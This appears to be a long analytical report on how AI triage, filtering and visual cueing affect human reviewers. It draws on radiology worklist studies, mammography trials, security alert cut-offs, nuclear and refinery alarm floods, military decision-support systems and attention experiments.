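This may explain why hospitals have reported such different results. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies of software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. One study found a significant saving of 12 minutes in the time from scan to report, and another found a saving of 7 minutes that could easily have been chance. For clots found on scans done for other reasons, one hospital's median time fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, but a different study found no significant change.

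Thompson and colleagues examined 11,252 chest scans from the University of Chicago, taken before and after the hospital installed triage software. During working hours, the mean time to report a scan with a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which was not significant. Their queueing model had predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. It also predicted that a fourth radiologist during working hours would nearly eliminate the software's time saving, because few scans would be waiting.

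The agreement between the model and the hospital data is encouraging, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that many other models would fit too. The before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed, and the 29 months after installation overlapped with the pandemic, ending in April 2022. The researchers had to discard nearly a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible, with reports finished before the scans.

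All of this assumes that the software changes the order of the list. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises Momin and colleagues' review of 38 studies, in which systems that reordered the reading list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for systems that only sent a notice. The two groups of hospitals may have differed in other ways, but there was a similar result within a single centre, the University of Texas Southwestern. Pop-up notices about possible brain bleeds made no difference to waiting times there, while reordering the list reduced them, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. A radiologist who gets a notice still has to find the scan and decide whether to leave her place in the list, and on a busy shift she may well carry on in order.

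### Critical scans without a flag

An average waiting time doesn't show how long the longest waits are. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) studied the longest waits in a simulation based on a university hospital in Hamburg. They recorded when 1,408 X-rays arrived and were reported, used another 600 to estimate how common eight findings were, and then simulated 11,000 days, or about a million X-rays. The software ranked each X-ray by its most urgent predicted finding, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at the top.

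At a setting meant to limit false alarms, the software wrongly flagged 5% of X-rays without a pneumothorax and missed 18% of those with one. At a setting meant to limit missed cases, it missed 5% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and wrongly flagged 20% of those without. The study also tested a maximum waiting time, after which any X-ray moved to the front of the list regardless of its score.

| Order of the list | Pneumothorax: mean turnaround (minutes) | Pneumothorax: longest turnaround (minutes) | Normal X-rays: mean turnaround (minutes) |
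|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 | 80.2 |
| AI order, few false alarms | 35.6 | 1,178 | 113.9 |
| AI order, few missed cases | 36.7 | 1,293 | 101.8 |
| AI order, few false alarms, maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 | 114.4 |
| Perfect software | 30.3 | 320 | 131.5 |

The AI order more than halved the mean for patients with a collapsed lung, but the unluckiest of them waited almost five hours longer than under the old system. Making the software more sensitive did not help. Fewer patients lacked a flag, but those who did had more flagged X-rays in front of them, just as in the 50% row of the earlier table. (The longest turnaround is a single case out of tens of thousands, so small differences in that column could be chance.)

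Setting a maximum wait added an average of 3 minutes to the turnaround for patients with a collapsed lung, but shortened the longest turnaround by more than three hours. The limit works because it moves X-rays forward even when the software has missed a pneumothorax, though it also moves many normal X-rays forward. The longest turnaround was still longer than when X-rays were read in order of arrival. A department that wants a firm guarantee needs a shorter limit and enough radiologists to meet it.

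Other patients lack a flag because no product at their hospital is designed to detect their condition. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a clinic with software for blocked brain arteries and for subdural bleeds, which press on the brain from outside, but none for subarachnoid bleeds, which occur in the space around it. Patients with the two targeted conditions gained time and those with subarachnoid bleeds lost it, even though the study ranked subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural ones. More false alarms from the subdural product could help these patients, because it flagged some subarachnoid bleeds by mistake. With enough false alarms, their delay became a time saving.

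In a simpler simulation, software that looked only for blocked arteries saved the most time for patients who had them when it wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans it assessed. At that rate, patients with bleeds waited less than 15 minutes longer. More false alarms reduced the time saved and increased the delay for patients with bleeds to about 50 minutes. A supplier that measured only patients with blocked arteries would see the benefit shrink but miss the longer waits for patients with bleeds, which were most of the harm.

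US rules mostly focus suppliers on the patients the software targets. The triage software rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires tests showing that a product "will provide effective triage", for example by shortening the time to review for prioritised images. Suppliers must also report the accuracy of the underlying algorithm and break results down by important groups of patients, but the rule doesn't specifically require them to report how long other patients wait. Hospitals can now estimate this with the software behind the Mastrianni simulations, which the FDA added to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in May 2026. A hospital enters its own arrival rates, staffing and products, and the software estimates both the time saved and the delays. Nobody has yet checked its predictions for several products at once against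 a real department, partly because few hospitals record all the conditions and time stamps needed.

### Time spent on each scan

These queue models treat reading time as fixed. In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, for example, sorting by likelihood of abnormality cut the mean turnaround of abnormal X-rays by 8–29% in a simulation, but the simulation assumed that every X-ray took equally long to read. Real radiologists may well read faster once they reach the X-rays that the software rated least likely to be abnormal.

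Readers have an incentive to work faster because it shortens the wait for everyone, which reordering alone cannot do. In the earlier example, cutting the average reading time from 5 minutes to 4 reduces the average wait from 25 minutes to 8. A department with a backlog will notice the shorter waits within days. If faster reading also leads to more misses, the department may take months to find out, or may never notice.

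A Singapore study published in August 2026 shows how much reading time can fall (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). Eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years of experience first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, but this time software checked for ten findings, sorted the X-rays into four classes and put the most urgent first. The radiologists also had to use a new reporting tool, which showed each AI finding with a probability and a heat map. They accepted or rejected each finding, and the tool placed the accepted ones in an editable template.

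| Class assigned by the software | X-rays | Median reporting time, without and with AI | Median turnaround, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 28 | 3 minutes → 1 minute 56 seconds | 563 → 19 minutes |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 minutes → 55 seconds | 700 → 53 minutes |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 2 minutes → 33 seconds | 684 → 65 minutes |
| Normal | 415 | 2 minutes → 12 seconds | 672 → 64 minutes |

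When AI reordered the list, radiologists finished the typical critical X-ray 45 minutes before the typical normal one, whereas turnaround did not differ significantly between the classes without AI. But turnaround also fell by about 90% for normal X-rays, which had moved to the back of the list. Reordering cannot explain that drop, so nearly all of the reported improvement must have another cause.

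Faster reporting explains part of the 90% improvement in turnaround, but probably not all of it. Turnaround here means the time from the start of a reporting session, not from the scan. If the eight radiologists shared the work evenly, each had about 132 X-rays, which at 3 minutes apiece would take less than seven hours. Yet the median wait without AI was over 11 hours. The first round took place in the department's live workflow and presumably included long stretches when nobody was reading these X-rays. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to what another hospital would gain.

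The drop in reporting time is harder to dismiss, but the study's design allows several explanations. Everyone worked without AI first, so by the second round they had already seen every X-ray and practised the task. The four weeks between rounds may have been long enough to forget most of the images, but no group worked in the opposite sequence to check this. The second round also changed both the order of the X-rays and the reporting tool, and a ready-made template for a normal chest could save a lot of typing without changing how long the radiologist looks at the image. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the two changes. They also cite a randomised trial in an emergency department in which AI assistance with chest X-rays made no significant difference to efficiency.

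The 12 seconds is more worrying because it has to cover opening the X-ray, looking at it and finalising the report. Experienced radiologists can recognise a normal chest quickly, so some of these readings were probably adequate. We don't know how many, because the study did not measure accuracy.

Sridharan and colleagues offer some indirect reassurance. Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, so they did not simply accept whatever the tool proposed. They added a finding that the software had not flagged in 3.1% of cases. Rejecting a finding only requires looking at the place the software marked, whereas adding one requires searching the rest of the image. The 3.1% could mean that the software missed very little, or that the radiologists had largely stopped searching. The word "normal" may have discouraged them from searching. A useful first check would compare each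 radiologist's two reports on the same X-ray and have an independent panel review any finding that appeared only in the first.

### One reader or two

Breast screening provides much better evidence on the effects of giving low-scored cases less effort. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The reduced effort was an explicit policy, and the researchers could follow the women afterwards to check for missed cancers.

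*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Earlier interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload, according to ecancer (January 2026). If workload means the number of readings, 100 mammograms needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so nearly nine in ten had a single reader.

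Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, are the most relevant result for low-scored cases. If the software scores a cancer low and the only reader overlooks it, the screening records will not show the miss, but the cancer may be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them, but it is strong evidence that removing the second reader from most mammograms does not lead to many more missed cancers.

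The overall detection figures are weaker evidence that radiologists read the low-scored mammograms as well as before. The AI group had one fewer reader on low-scored mammograms and gained AI support on the rest, and the overall figures combine the two effects. In an invented example, 90 of 100 cancers are in high-scored mammograms and 10 are in low-scored ones. Without AI, radiologists might find 67 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, or 74 in total. With AI, they might find 76 and 4, or 80 in total. Screening as a whole would have improved even though detection in low-scored mammograms had fallen from 70% to 40%. The true loss may be zero. Measuring it would require randomly assigning a second reader to some low-scored mammograms and comparing the cancers missed with one reader and with two.

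The trial also does not show that 12 seconds is enough time to read a chest X-ray. A radiologist still read every low-scored mammogram, and the policy set the number of readers but not how long each one looked. A hospital that lets reading times fall after installing triage software is making a different change, and it has no comparison group with which to measure any harm.

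## Cut-offs and filters that keep items off the screen

A radiologist eventually opens even the scans that triage software scores low, but in jobs with far more material, low-scored items never appear on the screen. Suppose a company's computers record 10,000 suspicious events a day, of which 20 are critical, such as an intruder copying customer records, and the rest are harmless. The company's five security analysts each spend five hours a day reviewing events, and each review takes 15 minutes, so the team can review 100 events a day. A model scores all 10,000 events, and the software shows the analysts the top 100, which include 17 of the critical ones.

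This is a good filter, since analysts who picked 100 events a day at random would find a critical one only about every five days. But it still leaves three critical events a day among the 9,900 it hides, and the analysts cannot find those however carefully they work.

### How staffing sets the cut-off

The model produces only scores, so the company has to choose a rule for what to show. It could show every event above a fixed score, such as 0.8. The analysts might get 60 events one day and 300 the next, and they would have to leave most of the 300 unread. Or it could show the top 100, whatever their scores. That keeps the workload steady, but the score an event needs to be shown depends on what else happened that day. An event that scores 0.5 might be shown on a quiet Sunday but hidden on a busy Monday, although it is just as dangerous. This rule works worst during a large attack, when more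 than 100 events may be critical.

The value of extra analysts depends on how quickly critical events become rarer further down the list. The table's figures are based on two assumptions. The first is that doubling the number of events shown halves the number of critical events left hidden. The second is that, however long the list is, analysts recognise 90% of the critical events they open and mistake 10% of the harmless ones for critical.

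| Events shown per day | Critical events hidden | Critical events shown but dismissed | Total misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 18 |

Doubling the team prevents about 1.3 misses a day and adds about ten false alarms, while halving it causes 2.7 more misses. At 200 events, the analysts dismiss more critical events than the cut-off hides, so the company would probably gain more by helping them recognise the critical events they see than by lengthening the list again.

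If the company doubles the list without hiring anyone, each review can take only seven and a half minutes. The longer list then helps only if the analysts still recognise at least 83% of the critical events they open. Critical events would also make up 9% of the list instead of 17%, so the low-prevalence effect could make them easier to miss.

A company could instead set the cut-off by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a miss. If a review costs $20 and a missed critical event costs $20,000, an event is worth reviewing when

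p × 0.9 × $20,000 > $20

where p is the chance that the event is critical. That works out at about 1 in 900. Under the table's first assumption, the event at position N has a chance of roughly 300 ÷ N² of being critical, which is 3% at position 100 and falls to 1 in 900 near position 520. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, the company should therefore review about 520 events a day, five times as many as it can. The analysts may take an event's absence from the list to mean that it is harmless, when it may only mean that the company has five analysts.

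A filter that shows 17 out of 20 critical events on average may hide the others at random, or it may hide the same kind of event every day. If its errors are random, an intruder who causes five critical events has about a 1 in 13,000 chance that all five stay hidden. But if the model regularly gives a low score to the kind of event he causes, that kind is a blind spot, and the analysts will see none of the five. The average can be the same in both cases, so it does not show which kind of filter the company has.

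### Alarm floods

Control rooms in nuclear plants and refineries have often had the opposite problem of showing operators everything. An alarm goes off when a measurement such as pressure or temperature crosses a set limit. A single fault can push dozens of measurements past their limits within minutes, causing an alarm flood, with more alarms than operators have time to read.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then failed to close. The reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that over 100 alarms went off early in the accident and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The plant's designers had recognised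 the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

Fifteen years later, on 24 July 1994, an explosion struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticised screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

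If each alarm had taken 30 seconds to read and deal with, the two operators could have handled 44 of the 275. So even a control room that shows every alarm has a cut-off, set by the operators' time, and they deal with the alarms they happen to notice.

A filter alone might not have prevented either accident. The operators at Three Mile Island thought the valve was closed because of an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The commission also blamed poor training and procedures. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. False readings like these can also make a filter hide the wrong alarms, because engineers often use the state of the equipment to determine which alarms are relevant. At Three Mile Island, a filter that registered the valve as closed could have hidden the alarms that pointed to a leak.

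### Prioritising, suppressing and filtering alarms

In its guidelines, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes several ways to reduce the burden of alarms by whether operators can still reach the information. It uses "filtering" in a narrower sense than the everyday one.

| Method | What operators can see | When the guidelines accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising | All alarms, with the urgent ones more prominent | For all alarms, according to urgency and safety |
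| Suppressing | The main alarms, and the rest on request | For redundant or lower-priority alarms |
| Filtering | The main alarms only, because the software eliminates the rest | Only for alarms of no current use to the crew |

*YA 711 principles for alarm systems design*, which covers the petroleum industry, defines suppressing and filtering in much the same way. It adds shelving as a last resort, in which an operator manually removes a nuisance alarm from the main list for a time.

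The NRC says engineers should filter out, for example, a low pump pressure alarm after the crew has taken the whole system out of service. Engineers can demonstrate that this alarm has no significance, whereas a low score from a model means only that the event is probably harmless. By the NRC's standard, the security company should suppress its 9,900 low-scored events but never delete them, because three of them are critical.

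Under the guidelines, operators should also be able to call up suppressed alarms by a method that is not excessively complex. When one fault sets off a chain of predictable alarms, the software may show only the first, but operators should know that it has withheld the others. A label should remind them that a display has hidden data, and the software should alert them to significant changes in that data. Any key that restores the hidden data should have no other function. Operators should never have to scroll to see high-priority alarms, even under the worst credible conditions.

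NRC staff use the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* to review plant designs. The latest edition (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) does not list alarms among the sections it updates. For other process industries, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the European standard EN 62682 as good practice on managing alarms. Engineers can also consult the fourth edition of *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from EEMUA, an association of equipment users.

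NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reports the best available test of suppression. Six two-person crews of professional operators each completed 16 trials in a nuclear plant simulator in Norway. Rules for nuisance alarms cut the number of alarms by about half, and adding rules for redundant ones brought the cut to about 75%. In some trials the software suppressed the less important alarms, and in others it moved them to a separate low-priority list that stayed in view.

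Every crew detected and handled the faults, and the design of the alarm system made little difference to performance. The operators still preferred the largest reduction in alarms. They also preferred suppression to the separate list, which seldom contained anything useful and might be mistaken for the main list. But they did not want the software to eliminate alarms completely, because they used the extra ones to confirm what was happening. When they reviewed the alarms the rules had removed, they found nothing important.

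Six crews are too few to rule out a moderate effect on safety. The researchers also chose the faults in advance, but designers cannot anticipate every fault in a real plant, as the NRC researchers acknowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about operators' preferences than about plant safety.

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment in 2025 or 2026 on AI that filters plant alarms or security alerts. The older results may not apply to AI filters, because the simulator used fixed rules that operators could learn. An operator can remember that the software hides pressure alarms from idle pumps, but would find it much harder to predict a model's score that depends on hundreds of measurements at once. The NRC guidelines expect operators to understand how the system processes alarms.

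The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes a method in which software highlights the unusual alarms after a reactor shuts down automatically and leaves the others on the screen. Engineers can extend the method to other disturbances by using a simulator and past records to identify which alarms are common. Operators still face the full flood of alarms, though, and the software doesn't highlight a common alarm, even when it matters.

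### Options that never reach a commander

Military decision-support systems can leave out possible actions as well as warnings. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an analyst might use one. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of the damage to nearby civilian buildings. The analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already nearby. The software returns one option with a larger blast radius and a new damage estimate.

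Each step can drop something useful, such as the possibility that the vehicles are civilian, a lower-ranked target, a smaller weapon or the choice to wait. If four steps each kept 95% of the options a commander would want to consider, nearly a fifth would be gone by the end. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) raises a similar concern in its observations on Arthur Holland Michel's report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. People used to take part in each step separately. If software merges the steps into one output, the person in charge may only be able to approve or reject a finished plan.

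Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues in *The Triage Trap* that armies have misunderstood this problem. Military doctrine governs who may decide and assumes that this person can see the options. AI breaks that assumption by determining which options reach the commander. Talbert says this differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. When software filters out the other targets, the commander never sees them. Training commanders to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but it can't restore options they don't know about. Doctrine should therefore specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or uncertainty, even if this slows the decision.

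The distinction between visible errors and hidden options is sound in the clearest cases. A commander with perfect judgement and plenty of time would correct a recommendation the software had overrated, but he could not choose a target he had no way of discovering. Talbert notes that the 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns involved visible errors, because the crews could see the contradicting evidence.

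Many cases fall between these two. If the commander can call up the discarded targets with one click but never does, they are available to him but don't affect his decision. A commander who never asks what the list left out is making an error of omission, which standard accounts count as automation bias. It would be more useful to ask how much effort it takes to find a withheld option, and whether anything prompts the commander to look. Scepticism can still help if he has a way to see the withheld options.

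Human staff officers also filter, discarding most of the possibilities they consider before they brief a commander, who usually accepts this because he has no time to hear them all. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* points out that simplifying is part of the software's purpose, and that such systems can present a wider range of options than people would have had otherwise. If a staff thinks of five plans and presents three, while software generates 100 and also presents three, the software has withheld 97 plans and the staff only two, but the software's three may still be better. The important measure is how often the three include the plan the commander needed.

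There are still reasons to treat software and staff differently. A commander can ask an officer what she left out and why. Different officers also tend to overlook different things, while one program used by 50 headquarters could repeat the same omission in all of them. But software can record every option it discards, which a busy staff is unlikely to do. Talbert gives examples but no measurements, so it is unclear whether commanders lose more good options to software than to their own staffs.

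The best-known example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to propose people as targets in Gaza. Journalists reported that operators spent little time reviewing each proposal. The Israeli military disputes these reports, and said in April 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested and does not base the argument on it. Even if the reports are accurate, operators who hastily approve a target on the screen are mainly failing to judge what they can see. The case would illustrate Talbert's separate point only if the software also kept better alternatives from them.

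### Adversaries who learn the filter

An intruder or an enemy force, unlike a pump, can change its behaviour to avoid setting off an alarm, so a filter's past performance is a poor guide to how well it will work against them. The security company may know that its filter showed 17 of 20 critical events last year, but an intruder can choose methods that resemble the three it missed. He doesn't need to understand the model to do this. Noticing which of his actions get a response may be enough.

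An attacker can make his activity look ordinary so that it scores below the cut-off, or create decoys that score above it. Decoys are especially effective against a list of fixed length. If 50 high-scoring decoys enter the company's top 100, only 50 places remain for everything else, and under the earlier assumptions the number of hidden critical events rises from three to six. If the cut-off were a fixed score instead, the decoys would push nothing off the list, but the analysts would have 50 more events to review.

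Talbert describes a training exercise in which AI monitored a hotel's cameras. A man in a simple disguise left by a side exit with his head lowered, and the software ranked that camera's video below more confident matches elsewhere. After an independent sensor suggested he had gone, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. This depended on the system having kept the low-ranked video and on the sensor giving the analyst a reason to check it. Talbert also cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real forces and the side that fell for the decoys lost about half of its own forces. An anecdote and incomplete reports cannot establish how often such tricks work.

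Armies have particular reason to expect this behaviour. The ICRC notes that opponents deliberately act in unpredictable ways, which can quickly make a model's training data obsolete. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an enemy could feed a system false sensor data or tamper with its training data. Random checks offer little protection against a single hidden act. If the company's analysts reviewed ten of the 9,900 hidden events each day, each event would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seen. A second filter that uses different data would probably protect better, because the intruder would have to look ordinary in both sets of data.

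### Making hidden items easier to find

A count of the events the software has withheld is easy to display, but analysts would soon ignore a total like "9,900 events hidden" if it appeared every day. They could learn more from a count by type, shown beside the usual number. If the software normally hides 20 failed logins from one office and today it has hidden 140, somebody should look. Showing the score of the last event on the list would also help. If that score is much higher than usual, the cut-off is excluding events that would have appeared on an ordinary day.

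Retrieval works best when it starts from something the operator is already investigating. Nobody can browse 9,900 events, but an analyst studying a suspicious login could open every hidden event from the same computer in one step. Talbert warns that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will approve by default. However, an easy way to look further will not help much if superiors judge operators only on speed, an incentive Talbert thinks can make any interface ineffective.

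Requiring systems to show competing hypotheses goes further, because operators see the alternatives without asking. For a suspected missile launcher, the screen might also show the reasons it might be a civilian lorry, the evidence that would settle the question and the option to wait. The United States would probably need new rules to require this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They want the directive to require careful human review of every target that AI generates.

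Showing alternatives takes up the operator's time. If showing two rival explanations for each event tripled the review time, the security team could review only 33 events a day, and the number of hidden critical events would rise from three to nine. The duty to show alternatives therefore makes more sense for a few irreversible decisions than for a long list of warnings. Talbert would relax such safeguards for missile defence, where seconds matter, and keep them for planned strikes.

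The alternatives also have to be genuine. A supplier could meet the duty by adding two weak options that make the first look better. A model that overlooked the civilian explanation when ranking the targets may also overlook it again when asked for alternatives. The ICRC recommends that users be able to check a system's output against another source of information, which gives them a better chance of noticing what the system left out.

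## Marks and highlights within an image or map

A mark on an image or map can show operators where to look first. If the mark is correct, they find the critical item sooner, but the time they spend on the marked area may leave them less time for the rest of the image.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model to estimate how much time a mark can save. Suppose a scene has n objects, each takes T seconds to inspect, and confirming the target and responding takes another a seconds. Without help, people find the target after inspecting half of the objects on average. With a correct mark, they inspect only one:

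Search time without a mark = a + nT ÷ 2

Search time with a correct mark = a + T

The researchers' experiment had 48 objects, and they estimated that each took about 0.4 seconds to inspect. Inspection would therefore take 9.6 seconds without a mark and 0.4 seconds with one.

Wrong or missing marks do harm when people accept the wrong object or stop searching before they reach an unmarked target. By the same arithmetic, someone who checks a wrongly marked object, rejects it and then searches the rest loses only 0.4 seconds. A target with no mark should take no longer to find than it did without the software.

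### Military search tasks

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an early series of experiments, funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, on attention with helmet-mounted displays, which show information over the wearer's view of the world. People searched a simulated landscape for military targets while a cue pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but people became worse at detecting threats that had no cue, even though those threats had a higher priority. This effect is an example of attentional tunnelling.

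Warden and colleagues describe a later experiment in the series, in which soldiers used cues that were sometimes wrong. An arrow on the helmet display helped soldiers more than a handheld screen did when the arrow was right, but it also misled them more when it pointed to something that was not a target.

Their own experiment found a similar trade-off. They gave 56 psychology students an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the real surroundings. The students studied a picture of one of 48 similar objects made from coloured toy blocks for five seconds, then searched a room for it. They searched either without help or with one of three aids: an arrow that pointed to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a copy of the picture that stayed in view. The aids were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half. On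 those trials, the target was not in the room, the arrow and map pointed to a lookalike, and the correct response was to report the target absent.

Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. The map gave nearly the same results. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. Students who resisted a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who followed it. Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13% is based on 56 trials, but the difference between the arrow and the picture is too large to be due to chance.

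Averaged over trials where the aid was right and trials where it was wrong, accuracy was about 76% with the arrow, 74% with the picture and 65% without help. Students were also much faster with the arrow, and they took longer with the picture than with no aid. The picture may still be the better aid if following a wrong arrow means firing at a civilian lorry.

The target was missing whenever the aid was wrong, so the experiment measured how readily people accept a wrong mark. It could not show whether they overlook an unmarked target elsewhere. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Flinders University in Australia, examined that question. Inattentional blindness means failing to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. Participants played a video game in which they watched over an area and clicked on every threat they saw. In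 some conditions, a cue pointed to the common threats but never to a rare kind.

The three experiments had mixed results. In the first, the rare threat appeared repeatedly. Cues improved detection of the common threats and tended to reduce detection of the rare one, though the latter effect was not clear. In the second, each person met the rare threat only once, and people with cues missed it more often. This happened even with uninformative cues, perhaps because they cluttered the screen. In the third, which used virtual reality, people with uninformative cues did about as well as people with none, while the results for informative cues resembled the earlier ones.

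Showing each person a threat only once is closer to real surveillance work, because people who have seen it several times know to look for it. However, it gives the researcher only one result per person. Suppose 30 people have cues and 30 do not, and the threat is missed by 50% of those with cues and 30% of those without. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is about 12 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

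*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three more experiments, on a wide desktop screen, in augmented reality and in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target that was sometimes cued and a less expected, high-priority target that was never cued. Cues improved the search, but people often followed wrong ones. There was only a trend towards missing the high-priority target. The experimental evidence that people follow wrong marks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that correct marks make them miss other things.

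### Cancers with a correct mark, a wrong mark or none

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) measured misses in all three cases. The researchers pasted images of real tumours into normal mammograms and taught volunteers with no medical training to recognise them. Each experiment used a separate group of 24 people.

In the first two experiments, volunteers looked for one particular cancer, without marks in one experiment and with them in the other. The next two repeated the comparison with four cancers and four benign masses. When volunteers had marks, 60% of the cancers had a red box around them, 20% had a box elsewhere in the breast and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. The table shows the share of cancers that volunteers missed when 2% of images contained a cancer. The averages for volunteers with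 marks are calculated from the 60–20–20 split.

| | One particular cancer | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who never had marks | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Average for volunteers with marks | 11.5% | 9.9% |

Correct marks reduced misses in both comparisons. For one cancer, though, extra misses elsewhere outweighed this gain, so volunteers with marks missed slightly more cancers overall than those without.

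Volunteers may have missed so many unmarked cancers partly because cancers were rare among unmarked images, a low-prevalence effect. About one in 190 unmarked images contained a cancer, compared with one in 50 images for volunteers who never had marks. Volunteers with marks spent 0.67 seconds on images that had neither a cancer nor a box, while the group without marks spent 0.93 seconds on cancer-free images. Practice could explain some of that difference, since the group with marks read 5,000 images at low prevalence and the other group read 1,000. When half of the images contained a cancer, volunteers missed only 1.7% of the unmarked cancers, so a test with many cancers would have hidden most of the problem.

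With several kinds of mass, volunteers with marks were worse at telling unmarked cancers from harmless tissue than the group without marks. They missed 16.3% of unmarked cancers, compared with 20.0% in the group without marks, but they avoided extra misses by raising many more false alarms. They reported a mass on 32% of unmarked images that had none, compared with 13% in the group without marks. Applying the earlier formula for sensitivity to these averages gives a d′ of roughly 1.4 for unmarked images and 2.0 for the group without marks.

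A box in the wrong place also made volunteers worse at judging a cancer they had found. They correctly called it cancerous 60% of the time, compared with 74% when the image had no box. They may have assumed that the software had already analyzed the mass and classified it as harmless.

These percentages should not be applied to radiologists, who have years of training and typically spend much longer on each image. Still, there is some evidence that radiologists behave similarly. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities outside the marked areas. It also cites work by Hupse and colleagues in which more experienced readers relied less on the marks.

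### Where radiologists look

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) reported an eye-tracking study with a modern AI product. Twelve radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read the mammograms both without AI and with the product, which marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100.

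| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (p = 0.06) |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds | No |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds | Yes |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | No |
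| Share of the breast area covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |

AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The area covered is everything within 2.5 degrees of a point where the eyes rested.

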